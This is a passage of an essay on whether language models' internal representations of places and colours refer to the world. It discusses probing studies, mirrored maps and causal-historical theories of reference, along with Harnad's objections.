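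| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system | Nothing, because a text-only model has no such representations |
| Relational | Other words and representations | Names of nearby places have related representations |
| Communicative | What two speakers have agreed they mean | Nothing, because the probe's input is a name and not a conversation |
| Epistemic | Facts in a store of knowledge | The model holds approximate coordinates, though not precise ones |

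The evidence is strongest for relational grounding, which some researchers think is the kind that matters most. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning arises from conceptual role, that is, from how internal states relate to one another. On this view, a model in which "Cairo" is suitably related to "Nile", "Egypt" and "Alexandria" has part of the meaning of "Cairo", even if nothing connects the word to the city.

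Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that many different networks of words could be equally coherent, so something has to explain why a particular one fits our world. They object similarly to sensorimotor, communicative and epistemic grounding, because each connects one representation to another without explaining how any representation comes to be about the world. They conclude that Harnad's problem is about referential grounding.

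### Is the structure the same?

The first premise is only roughly true of geography, because models sort places by country much better than they order them within countries. Static word embeddings also contain a good deal of the same structure. This is consistent with the premise, which doesn't concern where the structure comes from, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts both premises. They would have to accept that a fixed table of word vectors refers to places too, though less precisely than Llama-2 does.

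Colour is a comparison case whose structure is better understood. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared language models' representations of colour names with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. The names came from 51 people who had each named 330 colour samples. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all small and old by current standards.

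One of their tests used only similarities between pairs. For the 18 most common colour names, they checked whether colours that look alike also have similar representations. They put every name into the same sentences, such as "the skirt is red", to keep the context constant. Kendall's τ was 0.24 for BERT's best layer. Ignoring ties, this means that about 62% of comparisons between two pairs came out in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Shuffling the colours removed the effect.

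In the other test, they trained a linear map from the models' representations to the CIELAB coordinates and subtracted its score on shuffled colours. The static and co-occurrence baselines again came close:

| | Pairwise test (τ) | Linear map (share of variance, after subtracting the control) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| fastText (static) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
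| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |

BERT and CIELAB were similar mostly in their broad clusters of colours. In both, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within clusters did not match consistently. The geographic probes showed a similar pattern with countries. Colour words that often appear in fixed expressions also matched perception less well, presumably because "red" in "red tape" has little to do with colour.

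It matters for the second premise that the pairwise test compares only relations within each space, while the linear map is trained on known colour coordinates. Geographic probes are linear maps of this kind, trained on known place coordinates.

### Which way is north?

Suppose a model represents three towns by points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), in kilometres. The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres. We can mirror this map or give it a quarter turn without changing any distance:

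| | First town | Second town | Third town | The second town is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | east of the first |
| Mirrored | (0, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 4) | west of the first |
| Quarter turn | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (−4, 3) | north of the first |

We can't tell from distances alone which of these maps is right. We also need to know which way is north, and in a probe study the researcher's coordinates provide that. In the invented example with Riga, Manila and Jakarta, the probe's weights were 14 and 3, and it put Cairo at 36 degrees north. If we reverse the sign of every latitude and train again, the weights become −14 and −3, and the probe puts Cairo at 36 degrees south. Its R² on the reversed latitudes is still 0.92, so the activations support an upside-down map just as well.

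The model's use of the word "north" doesn't settle whether place names are grounded. If moving a town along some direction in the activations made the model describe it as further north, that direction would be connected to the word, but "north" is itself another word in Harnad's dictionary. If "north" and "south" were swapped everywhere in the training text, a model trained on the new text could have exactly the same internal structure, with the two words in each other's places. The difference in meaning between the two versions would come from how people use the words outside the text.

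A shared structure also doesn't determine what the points stand for. Four points in a line could match four towns along a coast road, the same towns in reverse, or four sisters arranged by age. Twelve evenly spaced points in a circle can match the months of the calendar in 24 ways, since January can be any of the points and the months can run in either direction. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, philosophers have known since the 1920s that such matches are easy to find if any relation between any things counts.

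A defender of the second premise can reply that real maps are irregular. If three towns are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, only one way of pairing them with the three points preserves the distances. With thousands of cities, a close match with some unrelated set of things would be a remarkable coincidence. This answers the worry about accidental matches well, but irregularity can determine which point stands for which city only if something else already makes the points stand for cities and closeness in the activations stand for closeness on the ground.

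Errors are a further problem. When a model places Portland, Oregon, south of Toronto, we say it is wrong about Portland because we take the name to refer to Portland wherever the model puts it. If a name referred to whatever place best matched its position in the model, "Portland" would refer to somewhere further south, and the model would have made no mistake. So the match between the model's map and the world can't be the only thing that fixes reference.

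### Adding a few fixed points

The weaker form of the second premise survives these objections. If something else supplied a few fixed points, the map's structure could determine which places most of the names refer to. On a flat map with a known scale, fixing the positions of two towns leaves only two possible layouts, which are mirror images of each other, and fixing a third town off the line through them determines which layout is correct.

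Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. In their spatial task, the prompt contained grids of text characters in which a special character marked a position, along with the word for that position, such as "left" or "north". The models saw examples for only some of the words and had to apply the others. Only GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could do this.

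GPT-3 also generalised to rotated grids. If the examples put "north" on the right and "east" at the bottom, "south" belongs on the left. A model that had memorised "south" as the bottom of a grid would get this wrong.

The colour task worked in the same way. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), which reviews the experiment, the prompt contained 60 colour codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum. One example paired red, green and blue values of 255, 165 and 0 with "orange". The model then had to name colours from a different part. Patel and Pavlick repeated the test after rotating the codes, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours, and after shuffling them, which destroyed those relations.

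| Pairing of codes and names | Correct name among the model's top three |
|---|---|
| Normal | 36% |
| Rotated | 36% |
| Shuffled | 13% |

The equal scores in the first two rows are hard to explain if the model was looking up memorised codes. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text-only models may learn a conceptual structure rich enough to be grounded with little further data. But in the rotated test, the model used whichever orientation the examples provided, so its structure alone had not already fixed which colour or direction each word stands for.

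The model learned from these examples to relate pieces of text to other pieces of text, since a colour code is a string of digits and the grid was made of characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière still count the task as involving the world, because the correct answer depends on facts about colour. That seems too generous for the rotated version, where the researchers' examples make the normal names wrong.

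Models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, still struggled to use unfamiliar layouts in experiments by Lepori and colleagues. Their scores are not comparable with those from Patel and Pavlick's experiments, because the newer models had to work out the layout from a walk, whereas Patel and Pavlick's prompts showed each position directly.

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who worked on the colour study with Abdou, has proposed that images could provide the fixed points. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes the proposal as matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. The vector for "Cairo" might then be linked to pictures of Cairo. In a study that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, Søgaard and two colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision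 models trained only on images. They could fit accurate linear maps between the two kinds of model, and larger models were more similar in structure.

This is better evidence for the first premise than a probe score, because the two sets of representations came from different data. It also links some words to pictures of what they name. But the image representations are vectors too, and Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting vectors to other vectors does not explain how any of them refers to an object. A supporter of the proposal could answer that cameras produce images through contact with the objects. That may be right, but it relies on how the images were caused as well as on their structure.

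### Reference through causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can refer to things, but not because of structure alone. Their account, which draws on philosophical theories of representation in animals, has two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

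For the first condition, they appeal to the people who wrote the training text. Residents, travellers and surveyors have been to Cairo, and their writing reflects what they found. Most people have never handled enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. A language model would be one more link in such a chain. This also explains how a model can be wrong about Portland, since its use of the name goes back to people who were talking about Portland.

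However, an internal state that carries information about a place represents that place only if the model uses the information. Smoke, similarly, carries information about fire but represents it only for a system that uses smoke as a sign of fire. A high R² is therefore weaker evidence of representation than the interventions are. Gurnee and Tegmark's edits to a time neuron are evidence that the model uses information about dates, but the evidence is less clear for latitude and longitude.

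The second condition is harder to meet with text prediction alone, because a prediction counts as successful if it gets the next token right. A model could do well by continuing a false travel story with more false details. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Human raters compare a model's answers and are asked to reward truth, among other things. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model say correctly where Cairo is, that state's success depends on Cairo's actual location.

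This argument does not cover the Pythia models, which were trained only to predict text. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction may be enough in narrow, rule-governed domains, as when a network is trained on the moves of a board game. Ordinary writing about cities is much less constrained. For fine-tuned models, nobody has yet shown that training selected their geographic representations for accuracy about places. Researchers could look for evidence by probing and editing the same model before and after fine-tuning on geographic questions.

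If this account is right, a map is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to a place. A model could refer to Cairo if it stored a list of useful facts about the city, even without coordinates. An accurate map that played no part in the model's answers might not enable it to refer to the city.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory behind the second condition gained its support from cases involving animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. In Cojocariu's view, training selects language models for using language well, and any link they have to the world comes from human raters. Raters do provide such a link. For example, a rater who looks up the capital of Australia and marks "Canberra" as correct has checked the answer for the model. But Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that a model's reference depends on people.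 The disagreement is over whether reference that depends on others still counts as reference. The example of uranium suggests that it sometimes does, since many people can refer to uranium while relying on experts to identify it.

### Learning about the world second-hand

Harnad took up the same question in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. A correspondent had argued that language models are grounded indirectly, through the experiences of the people whose words they learn from, much as blind people learn about colour from those who can see. Harnad agreed that most words can get their meaning from other words, citing work on dictionaries in which about 1,000 grounded words were enough to define all the rest. But he argued that those 1,000 need a direct connection to the world, through the ability to recognise and handle what they name. Blind people understand what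 others tell them about colour because they have their own experience through touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model lacks.

On Harnad's view, a person can understand the name "Cairo" without having visited the city. Someone who has never left her village already knows what distance and direction are from walking around it with the sun on one side or the other, and she can learn the rest from an atlas. A text-only model lacks this experience of distance and direction, which would also determine how its internal map is oriented.

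Coelho Mollo and Millière answer this kind of objection with their own thought experiment, in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network's word for a football would be connected to the look of the ball and the movement of a kick. But this network, too, would have learned only from data produced by other people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that rich sensory connections don't guarantee reference, and that a text-only model could refer without them. In their 2026 post, they concede that depending entirely on other people for these connections differs substantially from the biological case.

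The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks whether words mean anything to the model itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model's internal states are about things in the world, and they explicitly leave open whether it understands them. A model could therefore meet their conditions without meeting Harnad's.

Pezzulo and colleagues give a biological version of Harnad's view. They argue that animals develop world models by acting in the world and regulating their bodies, and that humans add language later. A child, for example, has broken things before learning the word "fragile". The brain's navigation system seems to be largely organised before an animal has explored anything, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. Places also have value to an animal because it needs food, water and safety, so no outside trainer has to supply that value.

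Acting in the world would also solve the problem of the mirrored map. A rat whose map was reversed relative to its body would turn left for food on its right and find nothing. A reversed map has no such consequence for a text-only model if the direction words are reversed too. A chatbot that gives directions falls between the two, because a lost user may complain and developers can train the model on the complaint.

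Robots that learn from action are more like the rat. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent systems from Google and the company Physical Intelligence that train on images, language, body position and movement together, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that several such systems are built on pretrained language models, and that people still select most of the data instead of letting the robot gather it.

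Pezzulo and colleagues allow that active learning and passive learning from text or other ready-made data may lead to similar representations of space. A probe could then give the same score for a robot that had explored a city and a model that had only read about it, even if only the robot met Harnad's standard for grounding.
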